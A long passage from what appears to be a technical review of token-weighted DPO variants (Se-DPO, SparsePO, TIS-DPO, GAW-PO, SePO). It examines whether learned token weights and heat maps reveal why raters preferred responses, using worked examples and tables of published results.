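Weights add another ambiguity because each token contributes w(t) × β × log[p(t)/q(t)] to the loss, so for a fixed β only the product of weight and log-ratio matters. A weight of 0.5 with a log-ratio of 4 contributes the same amount as a weight of 1 with a log-ratio of 2, but the token has become about 55 times as probable in the first case and about 7 times as probable in the second.

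If two tokens have equal log-ratios, any division of the same total weight between them gives the same weighted sum. If both log-ratios are 2, weights of 1 and 1 give a sum of 4, and so do 2 and 0, or 0.3 and 1.7. The division still affects the next training step, because a token with twice the weight gets twice the gradient. Weights that developers fix in advance therefore steer the training. But when a method learns its weights from the same loss, that loss can't determine which division it learns, because the loss is the same for all of them. At the start of training, the loss gives no information about the weights, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the token's log-ratio, which is still zero.

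Developers have to add a constraint to get a definite answer. Without one, a method that learns its weights could lower the loss just by rescaling them. At a gap of 1, doubling every weight reduces the loss from 0.313 to 0.127 with no change in the language model. Zhao and colleagues make the weights in each response average 1 because, they write, the weights could otherwise shrink toward zero and trivially reduce the loss. Shrinking the weights reduces the loss only for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, but the constraint prevents rescaling in either direction.

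Because the weights in each response average 1, a response full of good reasons has the same average weight as a response with none. A dark word is therefore dark only relative to the other words in the same response. Normalisation also favours concentrating the weight on a few tokens if nothing else restricts the weights. For example, if a chosen response has two tokens with log-ratios of 2 and 1 and a total weight of 2, equal weights give a weighted sum of 3. Putting all the weight on the first token gives 4 and a lower loss.

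Another option is a penalty for every token the mask keeps. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) outlines such a method. Suppose two tokens each add 2 to the gap and nothing else contributes. The table shows the loss plus the penalty for two penalty sizes.

| Tokens kept | Loss alone | With a penalty of 0.05 per token | With a penalty of 0.2 per token |
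|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.327 |
| Both | 0.018 | 0.118 | 0.418 |

The smaller penalty keeps both tokens. The larger penalty keeps only one, and since the tokens are equally useful, which one it keeps depends on chance during training. The resulting picture would make one word look decisive and the other irrelevant, although they contributed equally.

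Se-DPO instead resolves the tie with a fixed network, which gives two tokens in the same response the same weight if their implicit rewards are equal in size and the reference model is equally uncertain about both. Because this follows from the network's design, the weights would be equal even if the rater had cared about only one of the tokens.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) show that equivalent rewards can look very different when plotted. They drew heat maps of rewards for an agent moving around a grid of 100 squares, where only one goal square had a reward. Adding a potential based on the distance to the goal made the map hard to read but left the optimal behaviour unchanged. They then searched among the equivalent rewards for the sparsest one and recovered something close to the original. The search worked because the original reward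 was simple. They propose showing users several equivalent versions, chosen by different criteria such as sparsity and smoothness. If a method would produce a sparse map of token weights whatever the rater's reasons were, the map doesn't establish that those reasons were sparse.

### Zero weight and gradient entanglement

A zero in a mask is just as easy to misread, because tokens share parameters and a masked token's log-probability can change almost as much as a kept token's. For example, a model might have two parameters, with the log-probability of a kept token having the gradient (1, 2) and that of a masked token having the gradient (2, 1). A training step that moves the parameters by (0.01, 0.02) raises the kept token's log-probability by 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.05. It also raises the masked token's by 0.01 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.04, which is 80 percent as much, even though the masked token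 has a weight of zero.

A masked token also stays in the context. Frequency-hard DPO gives "on" a weight of zero, but the model still receives "on" as input when it predicts "Mondays" in "closed on Mondays". The update from "Mondays" can change how the network processes "on", so the model may have learned to respond to a word that the heat map leaves blank.

The two responses in a pair affect each other through the same shared parameters, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Let g+ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g− that of the rejected response's. After one small step of plain DPO,

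change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × (squared length of g+ minus g+ · g−),

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C × (g+ · g− minus squared length of g−),

where C is the step size times β times 1 − σ(gap), and the dot product g+ · g− is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. The following made-up values, in units of C, cover the possible outcomes.

| Squared length of g+ | Squared length of g− | g+ · g− | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
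|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Minimizing the loss widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in every row. But the chosen response becomes less probable in the second row, and the rejected one becomes more probable in the third. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient had the larger norm, in which case both responses tend to lose probability. Where that probability goes is a separate problem, called likelihood displacement.

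They also calculated how one training step changes the probability of each token when two responses differ in one word, as in "It is closed on Mondays" (chosen) and "It is open on Mondays" (rejected). The calculation uses a simplified model and assumes that the words after the difference are at least as probable in the chosen response as in the rejected one. In the chosen response, the step leaves the probability of "It is" unchanged, raises that of "closed", and lowers that of "on Mondays". Plain DPO gives all five words the same upward weight, so the heat map would be uniform even though their probabilities change differently.

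An experiment with GPT-2 small, an early language model, supports this pattern. Yuan and colleagues trained it to label the sentiment of short messages as positive or negative, with the correct label as the chosen response. The correct response became more probable when it consisted of the label alone. When they added the same words after the label in both responses, the correct response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the addition was longer. In one of their pairs, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those of some identical words were almost parallel. The formulas did not predict every outcome, however, because the probability fell in the versions with added words even though the condition for a rising probability still held. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for small steps was too loose.

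Masking shared words can reduce the entanglement. Saini and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected gradients at several points in a DPO run and found them less similar at every point when they left out the terms for shared tokens. They don't present masking as a general solution. With or without masking, the weights don't fully show how the words' probabilities will change, because they don't include the dot products between the words' gradients.

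### A stricter or a looser penalty

Huang and colleagues interpret a high weight as a stricter KL penalty, while Zhao and colleagues interpret it as a looser one. The Se-DPO paper's own reward equation supports the stricter interpretation, and a numerical example shows how far the Se-DPO loss departs from the intended penalty.

Suppose β is 0.1, the penalty strength β(t) at one token is 0.05, and the log-ratio is 4. The Se-DPO weight, β/β(t), is then 2. The reward equation multiplies the log-ratio by β(t), which gives 0.2 plus a term that depends only on the preceding text. The loss multiplies it by β and by the weight of 2, which gives 0.8. The weight would have to be 0.5 to agree with the reward equation. In the loss that Zhao and colleagues train on, the token's penalty strength is effectively 0.2, which is twice the usual strength instead of half. *TGDPO* (2025) separately derives a token-weighted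 loss in which the weight multiplies β in the penalty, in agreement with Huang and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues defend the stricter penalty by arguing that important tokens dominate the reward and are therefore the easiest to over-optimise. In an appendix, they also write that tokens with higher weights get larger gradients, so the model learns more from them. Both claims can be true because the penalty affects where training would end, while the gradients affect how it gets there.

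When one token's reward exceeds another's by 0.4 at a single position and β is 0.1, the difference between their log-ratios at the optimum is 0.4 / (0.1 × w), where w is the weight. The difference is 8 for a weight of 0.5, 4 for a weight of 1, and 2 for a weight of 2, so a token with a higher weight moves less here.

Preference labels, however, don't specify a reward for each position. Suppose instead that the weighted log-ratios of two tokens have to add up to 4, and that the tokens move independently and equally easily. If both weights are 1, as in plain DPO, each log-ratio reaches 2. If the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, training pushes the first token three times as hard as the second, and the log-ratios reach 2.4 and 0.8. The token with the higher weight moves further than its neighbour and further than it would under plain DPO. Tokens with higher weights can therefore depart further from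 the reference model, as Zhao and colleagues expect, but because of the stronger push and despite the stricter penalty.

Both derivations are also approximate. In Se-DPO, the terms that correspond to Z generally don't cancel between the two responses, because the responses have different contexts after the first token where they differ, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Huang and colleagues can't compute the exact optimum of their weighted objective, so they prove a limit on how far their formula can be from it. The limit is tight only when all weights are close to 1. In one of their datasets, the token with the most weight in a chosen response had on average 12.4 percent of the total, about 33 times the average token's share in a response of typical length. When weights are this uneven, their proof doesn't limit how far the formula can be from the optimum.

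### The log-ratio as a convention

Zhao and colleagues concede that token rewards are not unique, but defend the log-ratio as a convention that anyone can reproduce from the same trained model and reference model. They also cite better benchmark results as support for it.

This is a fair defence of the log-ratio, which is not an arbitrary way to measure how the model's probabilities changed. In the two-word example, the implicit token reward of 0.54 for "Sorry" correctly reflects the rise in its probability from 0.50 to 0.86. Two researchers with the same two models would get the same number.

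However, the convention doesn't identify which word the rater rewarded. In the example, the reward belonged entirely to "closed", so it would be wrong to read the same 0.54 as showing that the rater rewarded an apology. Reproducing the result can't correct this mistake, because everyone who follows the convention will make it. Better benchmark results can't correct it either. They are evidence that the log-ratio is useful for training, which it can be without identifying the word that mattered to the rater.

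We can draw firmer conclusions about features that all equivalent rewards share. When Jenner and Gleave applied their method to rewards that a network had learned from comparisons, the maps remained noisy even after the search for a simpler version. Because shaping could not remove the noise, they concluded that it probably reflected real errors in the learned reward. In the museum example, "It is closed" scores 3 higher than "It is open" in both versions of the token rewards, and no potential can change that difference. The difference is the effect of replacing "open" with "closed" in this sentence, and it doesn't divide into a share for each word.

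## What the weights look like when inspected

A convincing heat map of token weights is weak evidence of why a rater chose a response, because many sets of weights fit the same preferences. The evidence is stronger if the map would have looked different had the weights reflected something else, such as word frequency, position in the response, the model's uncertainty, or a setting the developers picked. Much of the published evidence consists of pictures of one or two responses, though a few papers also report measurements over many.

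### Single responses

The altered job-offer summary passes part of this test. The words that Rafailov and colleagues left unchanged had similar implicit token rewards in both versions, and the wrong job level stood out even though it came after the wrong salary. Position can't explain these differences, because the two versions match almost word for word.

The "250" in the altered version could stand out because the model found it surprising rather than because it is wrong. The correct salary was 38k, so "250" was probably unlikely even before preference training, and unlikely tokens have more room to rise. A token with a reference probability of 0.9 can become at most 1.1 times as probable, whereas one with a probability of 0.01 can become up to 100 times as probable. A surprising but harmless change, such as "thirty-eight thousand" for "38k", would help separate the two explanations. If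 those words stood out as much as "250k", the weights would be reflecting surprise rather than error.

Rafailov and colleagues asked for a larger study, but later papers cite the picture with varying caution. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on generating database queries, cites the work as evidence that DPO can direct reward to key tokens "to some extent". The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes token-level credit assignment as demonstrated, without that qualification.

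Two other pictures of plain DPO's implicit token rewards show less regular patterns. Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They found high rewards on a few words that express an opinion, such as "pretty" and "weak", but also on isolated words elsewhere, and they call the pattern inconsistent. In this review, however, "pretty" only means "fairly", as part of "the acting was pretty good". Its high reward may come from the word "good" after it, since implicit token rewards include the value of what usually follows.

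The third picture comes from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduces DPO-BMC, a weighted method. The task in the prompt is to sort 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number. Plain DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the two responses, apart from a lower reward for the wrong answer "13". After training with DPO-BMC, the words "descending order" had higher rewards and the errors had lower ones.

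The same quantity looks well targeted in one paper, inconsistent in another and nearly uniform in a third. The papers used different models and data, so all three descriptions could be correct. The colour scale also affects how much the rewards appear to vary. If the rewards in a response run from 0.02 to 0.05, a scale fitted to that range shows strong contrasts, while a scale from 0 to 1 shows almost none.

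The sharper DPO-BMC picture may also result from how the method works. Before training, GPT-4 makes the chosen response by improving the rejected one while staying close to its wording. During training, tokens that appear in both responses get a weight of 1. Tokens that differ get between 2 and 4 at the setting that worked best, with the highest weights on those to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This weighting would tend to make the rewards less uniform whether or not the differing words mattered to a rater. Two models can also produce very different pictures and still rank responses about equally well. On the paper's held-out pairs, DPO-BMC gave the chosen response the higher total reward 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for plain DPO.

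Liu and colleagues show token weights for one pair of responses from a safety dataset. The user asks how to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The chosen response calls this unethical and advises asking customers for permission, while the rejected one suggests pseudonyms, encryption, firewalls and a secure outside provider. Liu and colleagues report high weights on safety-related words in the chosen response and on words that promote dangerous content in the rejected one. They take this as validation of their method, though they admit the weights contain some noise.

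The rejected response is hard to interpret this way. It is bad because it offers encryption and firewalls, which are not dangerous in themselves, to someone who wants to misuse stolen data. A reader who already knows it was rejected could see almost any of its nouns as promoting danger, so the picture is easy to agree with.

These weights come from two models trained on opposite labels, so word frequency and position alone would not produce them. But the weights could reflect which words are typical of chosen responses across the whole dataset. "Unethical" would then be dark here even if the rater had cared only about the advice to ask permission. A pair in which the rater rejected a needless refusal would be a better test. The formula gives a low weight to a word in a rejected response if that word is typical of chosen ones, so "unethical" would be pale even though it was part of the reason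 for the rejection.

The film-review heat maps for SparsePO show each token's reward after multiplication by the mask, so a pale word may have a low weight, a small change in probability, or both. Christopoulou and colleagues report that one version of the method highlights only phrases that express an opinion, such as "watch it again". A second version, which uses the same mask for the rewards and the KL term, highlights more words and looks noisier. Both versions had the same preference data, so the highlighting depends partly on a design choice.

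In this experiment, a sentiment classifier rather than a person ranked the reviews, so the weights are unusually easy to check. One could delete "watch it again" from a review, rerun the classifier, and see whether the score falls more than it does after deleting "pretty good".

Zhao and colleagues describe their weights in words. Variable names tend to get more weight than comment markers in responses about code, and character names tend to get more weight in stories. They report that line breaks can get high weights in poetry, and attribute this to the breaks' role in a poem's structure. The same paper cites earlier work by Chen, Yang and colleagues, who saw large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks and treated them as a flaw. Each interpretation may be right in its own case. But if a highly weighted line break counts as structure in a poem and as noise in an essay, readers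 are using their own expectations to decide which it is.

### How many tokens a mask removes

Christopoulou and colleagues also measured sparsity, the share of tokens whose weight is zero. On chosen film reviews, the sparsity of the mask on the rewards began at about 80 percent, rose slightly, and then fell steadily to as low as 20 percent by the end of training. They suggest that the mask first picks out the most informative words and then includes more of them.

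The starting figure of 80 percent probably has another cause, because the loss gives no information about the weights at the very start of training. If the first measurement was taken close to that point, the figure mostly reflects the mask's initial coefficients and the reference model's internal states. The mask would have started just as sparse if the film reviews had been labelled at random.

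The later figures depend on β. The reward mask was least sparse near β = 0.8 and sparser at lower and higher values. The classifier's labels stay the same across this range, so the raters' role does not change. The same data could therefore produce a mask with 20 percent zeros, which would lead a reader to conclude that sentiment is spread over most of a review, or a mask with 80 percent zeros, which would lead a reader to conclude that it sits in a few words.

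Differences between tasks are better evidence that the masks respond to the preference. For code, where the chosen program passes its tests and the rejected one fails, the reward mask was much less sparse than for film reviews and varied by only about 4 to 6 points during training. This makes sense, because a single wrong indent or return value can break a program. Christopoulou and colleagues also found that different tasks worked best at different levels of sparsity:

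| Task | What made a response preferred | Sparsity that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Passing the tests | 20 to 40 percent |
| Summaries | Overall quality | 20 to 40 percent |
| Dialogue | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 60 to 80 percent |

They suggest that dialogue allows a sparser mask because one toxic term can be enough to make a response lose.

The comparison between film reviews and programs still varies more than the preference. The reviews came from GPT-2 Large and the programs from StarCoder, a model trained on code, so the mask received different hidden states in each case. Code also has a different mix of common and rare tokens. Training a mask on the same programs with shuffled labels would show how much of the difference is due to the text itself. Even then, sparsity only measures how many tokens a mask keeps, not whether they are the right ones.

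### The most heavily weighted words

Huang and colleagues provide the most systematic list of weighted words. For every token that occurred at least 100 times in their training data, they averaged the share of attention it received within a response. They did this for two Llama 3 models, a base version with only supervised fine-tuning and the Instruct version, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the top five tokens and their average share of a response's total weight.

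| Base, chosen | Base, rejected | Instruct, chosen | Instruct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, 12.4% | Ye, 82.1% | (Note, 12.7% | (Note, 12.8% |
| idence, 12.3% | Neutral, 12.1% | YES, 9.2% | Yes, 8.5% |
| Neutral, 11.8% | ye, 10.7% | "What, 8.4% | "What, 6.7% |
| POS, 11.5% | Completion, 9.9% | doesn, 6.4% | doesn, 6.2% |
| False, 10.2% | idence, 8.9% | wouldn, 6.1% | No, 6.0% |

Huang and colleagues point out that most of the base model's top ten tokens are words of judgement, such as "Yes" and "True", and that the Instruct model's top tokens also include negations such as "doesn". It seems reasonable for a judge to focus on such words, since one of them can reverse an answer.

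However, the lists for chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same, with seven of the top ten tokens appearing in both for each model. The fragment "(Note", which opens a remark in brackets, has almost the same share in both. This fits the design, in which the judge never sees the labels. A word that gets equal attention in winning and losing responses may be worth checking, but the list can't show whether it helped or hurt.

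Response length could explain much of the base model's list. The shares within a response add up to 100 percent, so the average share is larger in a shorter response. It is 0.4 percent in a chosen response of average length, 269 tokens, and 12.5 percent in an eight-token answer, which is higher than the share of any token in the base model's chosen list. "True", "Neutral" and "POS" look like answers to classification questions, and such answers are often a word or two long. A word like this could top the list even if its weight were average for its response.

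The correction for the attention sink also doesn't apply to very short answers, because Huang and colleagues reset the first token's weight only in responses of at least five tokens. This may be why "Ye", presumably the start of "Yes", has a weight of 82 percent. The loss multiplies each token's share by the number of tokens in the response, which removes most of the effect of length from training. Ranking the words by that product would give a fairer list.

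The weights vary widely within responses. In the base model's chosen responses, the standard deviation of the shares was 1.8 percentage points, nearly five times the average share in a response of typical length. So the method departs from plain DPO. But the variation would look the same if the attention followed position or punctuation, and Huang and colleagues write that they do not assume attention is interpretable.

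### Drift during training

If weights change during training, a heat map shows them at only one moment. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the choice of moment matters. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO, saving it at 15 points and tracking implicit token rewards in 200 examples. They then separately tested the weights that Se-DPO learns. In both tests, they picked the 20% of tokens with the largest values early in training and checked how many were still in the top 20% at the end.

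| Quantity | Overlap between early and final top fifth | Tokens in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the implicit token reward, plain DPO | 56% | About 11 |
| Learned weight, Se-DPO | 33.6% | About 7 |
| Two random selections | 20% | 4 |

The last column is calculated for a 100-token response, whose top fifth is 20 tokens. A heat map of Se-DPO weights from early in training would share only about three more dark words with the final map than expected by chance. Across all tokens, the early weights correlated at 0.493 with the final ones.

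Word counts, positions and the reference model's uncertainty all stay fixed during training, so none of them alone could cause this drift in the weights. It must come from the model in training and the small network that computes the weights. The raters' choices also stayed fixed, so an early and a late map of the weights can't both accurately show what the raters wanted.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the odd weights on punctuation and line breaks in earlier work reflect an early stage of training, and that the ranking of tokens settles as training goes on. Se-DPO therefore keeps all weights at 1 for a short time at the start. On their view, the weights should be interpreted at the end of training.

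As evidence that the weights settle, Zhao and colleagues report that the correlation with the final weights rises from 0.493 to 1.0. The last value has to be 1.0 because it compares the final weights with themselves, and weights that wandered at random would also become more similar to their final values near the end. Progressively smaller changes between neighbouring points would be better evidence, and Zhao and colleagues do report that the distribution of weights gradually stabilises. That could be due to the learning rate, which in their main experiments shrinks toward zero along a cosine curve, so the model changes less near the end whatever it has learned. If the test used the same schedule, a run with a constant learning rate would show whether the weights settle by themselves.

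Stronger evidence against the suspicion that the weights mark noise comes from the end of training, when the rank correlation between tokens' weights and how much their implicit rewards had recently fluctuated was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues also found that the link between the reference model's uncertainty and fluctuating rewards was strongest where rewards were small and weakened where they were large. Uncertainty is therefore a less likely explanation for the darkest words in a map from late in training than for the pale ones. The darkest words could still be stable for the wrong reason, for example because they are typical of chosen responses without having influenced any rater.

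### Comparison with words that people mark

A more direct check would be to ask raters which words decided their choice and compare their marks with the weights. None of the pictures or measurements above includes this comparison, and there doesn't seem to be a well-known study that does. Liu and colleagues mention human-annotated data only as a possible future improvement to their method.

Cost is one obstacle. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) calls human labels for single tokens expensive and time-consuming, and uses Llama 3 to produce them instead. The model scores each word of a search query 2 if it is relevant to the user's history and 1 if it is not, and scores tokens such as commas 0. If the weights agreed with these labels, that would show that two automatic methods pick similar words, but not that either picks the words that mattered to people.

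A study with human marks would also need a baseline. In the museum example, most people would mark "closed". A mask that only deletes common words also keeps "closed", so it would agree with the raters fairly often without using any preference labels. The weights would have to match the marks better than this mask does for the agreement to count as evidence for them. People may also be wrong about why they preferred a response, so it would be useful to ask them to choose again after the marked words have changed.

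When a program judges the result, the decisive token is sometimes known without asking a person. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a database query that is correct except for the column it selects. The method runs the query through the model twice, with and without information from the program that checked it, and scores each token by how much the model's prediction changes. The penalty for the wrong result falls mainly on the selected column, and the credit for correct formatting falls on the formatting tags. This is again a single example, but readers can check the highlighted word against a known error. The method also uses the checking program's information about the result, which a preference pair lacks because a rater's mark shows only which response won.

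## What happens when the weights are changed

Researchers can also replace the weights, train again and compare the resulting models. If the new model is worse, the original weights made a difference. But besides changing which tokens are emphasized, new weights can strengthen or weaken the total push on a response, add noise, or reverse the push on some tokens, and each of these can affect the result.

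### Random and equal weights

The largest published effect comes from TIS-DPO. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on a safety dataset with three kinds of token weights, sent the models harmful requests, and used the classifier Llama-Guard to judge the responses. They also tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions and uses a judge model to grade the answers out of 10.

| Token weights | Safe responses | Helpfulness score | MT-Bench grade |
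|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from two DPO runs | 96.7% | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| All equal to 1 | 74.9% | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| Random | 21% | 6.5 | 3.8 |

The comparison with equal weights is more informative, because equal weights bring the method close to plain DPO, which reached 74.4 percent. Extra computation explains little of the gap. TIS-DPO needs about three times as much training as DPO, but DPO reached only 79.8 percent when Liu and colleagues gave it three passes over the data. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the gap either, since halving or doubling all the estimated weights lowered the score by at most 1.5 points.

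A chosen token can weigh up to 4.48 and a rejected one at most 1.65, so some of the gain may come from giving more weight to the chosen response as a whole. A further test could train with one constant weight for all chosen tokens and another for all rejected tokens, each set to the average estimated weight on its side. This would show how much of the gain comes from the imbalance between the two sides and how much from the weights on particular words.

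The result for random weights depends on how Liu and colleagues drew them. They describe the weights as random numbers between L and U, which they set to −0.5 and 1.5. In their method, however, L and U are the limits on the log-ratio, and the weight is the exponential of the log-ratio, which is always positive. If they drew random log-ratios and exponentiated them, no weight was negative. But if they used the random numbers directly as weights, as they describe, and drew them uniformly from that range, about a quarter were negative.

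A negative weight reverses the training signal. It lowers the probability of a token in the chosen response or raises the probability of one in the rejected response, so part of the training would have taught the model to prefer the unsafe answer. Most of the negative weights would be small, so together they would make up only about 10 percent of the total absolute weight. Still, they may help explain the low figure of 21 percent. The comparison doesn't include the model before preference training, so it is unclear whether random weights made the model less safe or merely failed to make it safer.

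Random weights can do damage even if none is negative. Suppose the chosen response is "It is closed" and the rejected one is "It is open". In plain DPO, the upward push on "It" in the chosen response and the downward push on "It" in the rejected one cancel, because the token and its context are the same. If "It" gets a random weight of 1.2 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one, a net push of 0.9 remains, which trains the model to say "It" more often. With weights drawn evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, the leftover push on such a token would average two-thirds the size of a normal token's push, in a random direction. Equal weights don't add this noise, so a method can beat random weights without having identified which words matter.

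Liu and colleagues also varied the contrast between their estimated weights by multiplying the log-ratio by a constant before taking the exponential. The heaviest possible token in a response counts 2.7 times as much as the lightest with a constant of 0.5, 7.4 times as much with 1, and about 55 times as much with 2. The models trained with these weights gave safe responses 96.1, 96.7 and 95.9 percent of the time, respectively. A heat map of the weights would look almost flat with a constant of 0.5 and would show a few very dark words with a constant of 2, but the training results give hardly any reason to prefer one to the other.

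Liu and colleagues also tested changing the weights by position. In long responses, the estimated weights tended to rise toward the end, whether the response was chosen or rejected. They regard this as a bias and corrected it by shrinking each weight by 0.5 percent per position, which leaves the 200th token with 37 percent of its original weight. Safety rose slightly, to 97.9 percent. If they are right about the bias, the uncorrected weights had trained a very good model while overstating the importance of late words.

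### Controls that match the average weight

Dutulescu and colleagues ran two cleaner controls for their method, GAW-PO, which lowers the weights of rejected tokens and leaves chosen tokens at 1. One control gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the mean of the weights GAW-PO had computed. The other gave each rejected token a random weight between 0 and 1, drawn before training, so no weight was negative and the average was nearly the same. They trained each version three times, with β at 0.002, and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

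| Benchmark | GAW-PO weights | Same weight for all | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |

At this β, plain DPO loses almost all its performance. A constant weight of 0.489 prevents most of this loss, even though it treats every rejected token alike. This may be partly because roughly halving the downward push on rejected tokens leaves a net upward push on words that both responses share, which keeps ordinary text from becoming improbable.

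The advantage of 2.09 points over the constant weight is evidence that it matters which tokens the method spares. About 80 percent of that advantage comes from the three programming benchmarks, and more than half from HumanEval+ alone. On mathematics, the differences are mostly within one standard deviation. The larger gain on programming fits the method's purpose, because a rejected program usually contains many correct lines. It also fits the interpretation of a low GAW-PO weight as a warning about side effects. A model can write better programs because training spared correct syntax, regardless of why the rater preferred the other program.

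The main benchmark comparison in the same paper is harder to interpret because GAW-PO and plain DPO used different learning rates. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 with a rate of 0.00001, and DPO averaged 41.02 with a rate of 0.000002. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the higher rate and varied β, the two behaved similarly at the larger values of β, including the one used in the main comparison. TIS-DPO averaged 41.34, 0.32 points more than DPO. That difference is about one and a half standard errors if the benchmarks vary independently, and it is much smaller than the 22-point gain in safety. TI-DPO, without the extra term in its loss, scored 40.91, slightly less than plain DPO.

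### Frozen and changing weights

Zhao and colleagues tested whether Se-DPO benefits from updating its weights. Their control, Static-Credit, computes the weights once, after the short warm-up in which all weights are 1, and then freezes them. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins.

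| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Changing weights | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that token weights should change with the model. Their control supports a narrower conclusion, because it freezes the weights after roughly 4 percent of training, when they say the implicit token rewards are still noisy. A fairer test would take the final token weights from a Se-DPO run and keep them fixed while training a new model. If that model did as well as the original, the gain would come from having better weights rather than from updating them during training.

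The timing of the warm-up also affected the results in ways that are hard to explain. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1 percent without a warm-up, 28.8 percent with the default of 4 percent of training, 22.8 percent with 20 percent and 25.2 percent with 50 percent. Plain DPO scored 23.2 percent. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results for the four settings were within about 1.5 points of each other, and the version without a warm-up scored highest.

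Se-DPO had higher win rates than DPO but lower MT-Bench grades. In a second run with labels from PairRM, its average grade was 7.4, compared with 8.0 for DPO. It scored above 9 on writing, roleplay and the humanities, but only 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. Longer answers don't account for its higher AlpacaEval 2 result in the ArmoRM run. Its answers were 21 percent longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9.2 points after the length correction. These results are more simply explained by the weights changing what the model is good at than by the weights capturing what raters value. If the higher win rates are evidence for the second explanation, the lower grades must be evidence against it.

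### Training on selected tokens only

A stricter way to change the weights is to set most of them to zero. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, with a method called SePO. They first train a small model, the oracle, with plain DPO and score every token in the dataset by how much more likely DPO made it. They then train the larger target model on only the highest-scoring 30 percent of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30 percent in each rejected one. Unlike a frequency mask, this selection depends on the preference labels, because the oracle is trained on them.

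SePO had a higher Arena-Hard win rate than DPO on all five models they tested. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B it reached 15.5 percent, compared with 13.48 for DPO and 14.7 for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and trains on all tokens. They also varied the share of tokens kept. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for LLaMA2-Chat-7B:

| Share of tokens kept on each side | Win rate |
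|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.4% |
| 10 percent | 8.37% |
| 30 percent | 14.4% |
| 50 percent | 14.8% |
| More than 50 percent | About 14.7% |

Yang, Liu and colleagues take the plateau as proof that the remaining tokens add little, but the experiment always adds tokens in the oracle's order and never tests a random half. Any half might be enough, since tokens share parameters and the model learns similar things from many of them. The plateau also counts against the argument that training on all tokens is noisy, because adding the supposedly noisy tokens back did not visibly harm this model. For the smaller TinyLLaMA, however, adding rejected tokens lowered the win rate in four of five settings.

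The share of tokens needed also depends on the model. Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that 30 percent of the tokens works about as well as all of them for TinyLLaMA, while the two LLaMA2 models need 50 percent. All three models learned from the same preference data, so this share is a poor guide to how many words mattered to the raters.

Experiments with worse oracles give better evidence that SePO's selection is informative. When the oracle for TinyLLaMA was trained on less than 40 percent of the preference data, the target model ended up worse than it started. For the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 models, the thresholds were 50 and 70 percent. The size of the oracle mattered too. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model started with a win rate of 5.0 percent and reached 13 percent with a 410-million-parameter oracle, but only about 5.7 percent with a 70-million-parameter one.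 *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) scores tokens by comparing the model in training with a reference model instead of using an oracle, and also reports that selection works better when the reference model is stronger.

So a poor choice of tokens can undo the benefit of preference training. But a weak oracle probably also selects tokens more haphazardly, and may keep a shared word in one response while dropping it from the other, which would add the same kind of noise as random weights.

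### Masks without preference labels

Frequency-hard DPO takes the opposite approach to SePO. It removes about 50 of the most common tokens from the loss and chooses them without preference labels. Saini and colleagues support this choice with the test in which PairRM judged shortened responses. Random guessing would agree with the human labels 50 percent of the time, so the table also gives the share of above-chance agreement that each version keeps.

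| Text that PairRM judged | Agreement with human labels | Above-chance agreement kept | Average score margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 100% | 1.90 |
| Common tokens removed | 61.4% | 64% | 0.97 |
| As many random tokens removed | 56.67% | 37% | 0.60 |
| Common tokens only | 51.7% | 10% | 0.09 |

The two complementary fragments together keep only about three-quarters of the above-chance agreement. The rest depends on having common and rarer words in the same sentence, or on the text being readable. This test didn't involve training a model, so it can support the choice of tokens but can't show that the choice explains any gain from training.

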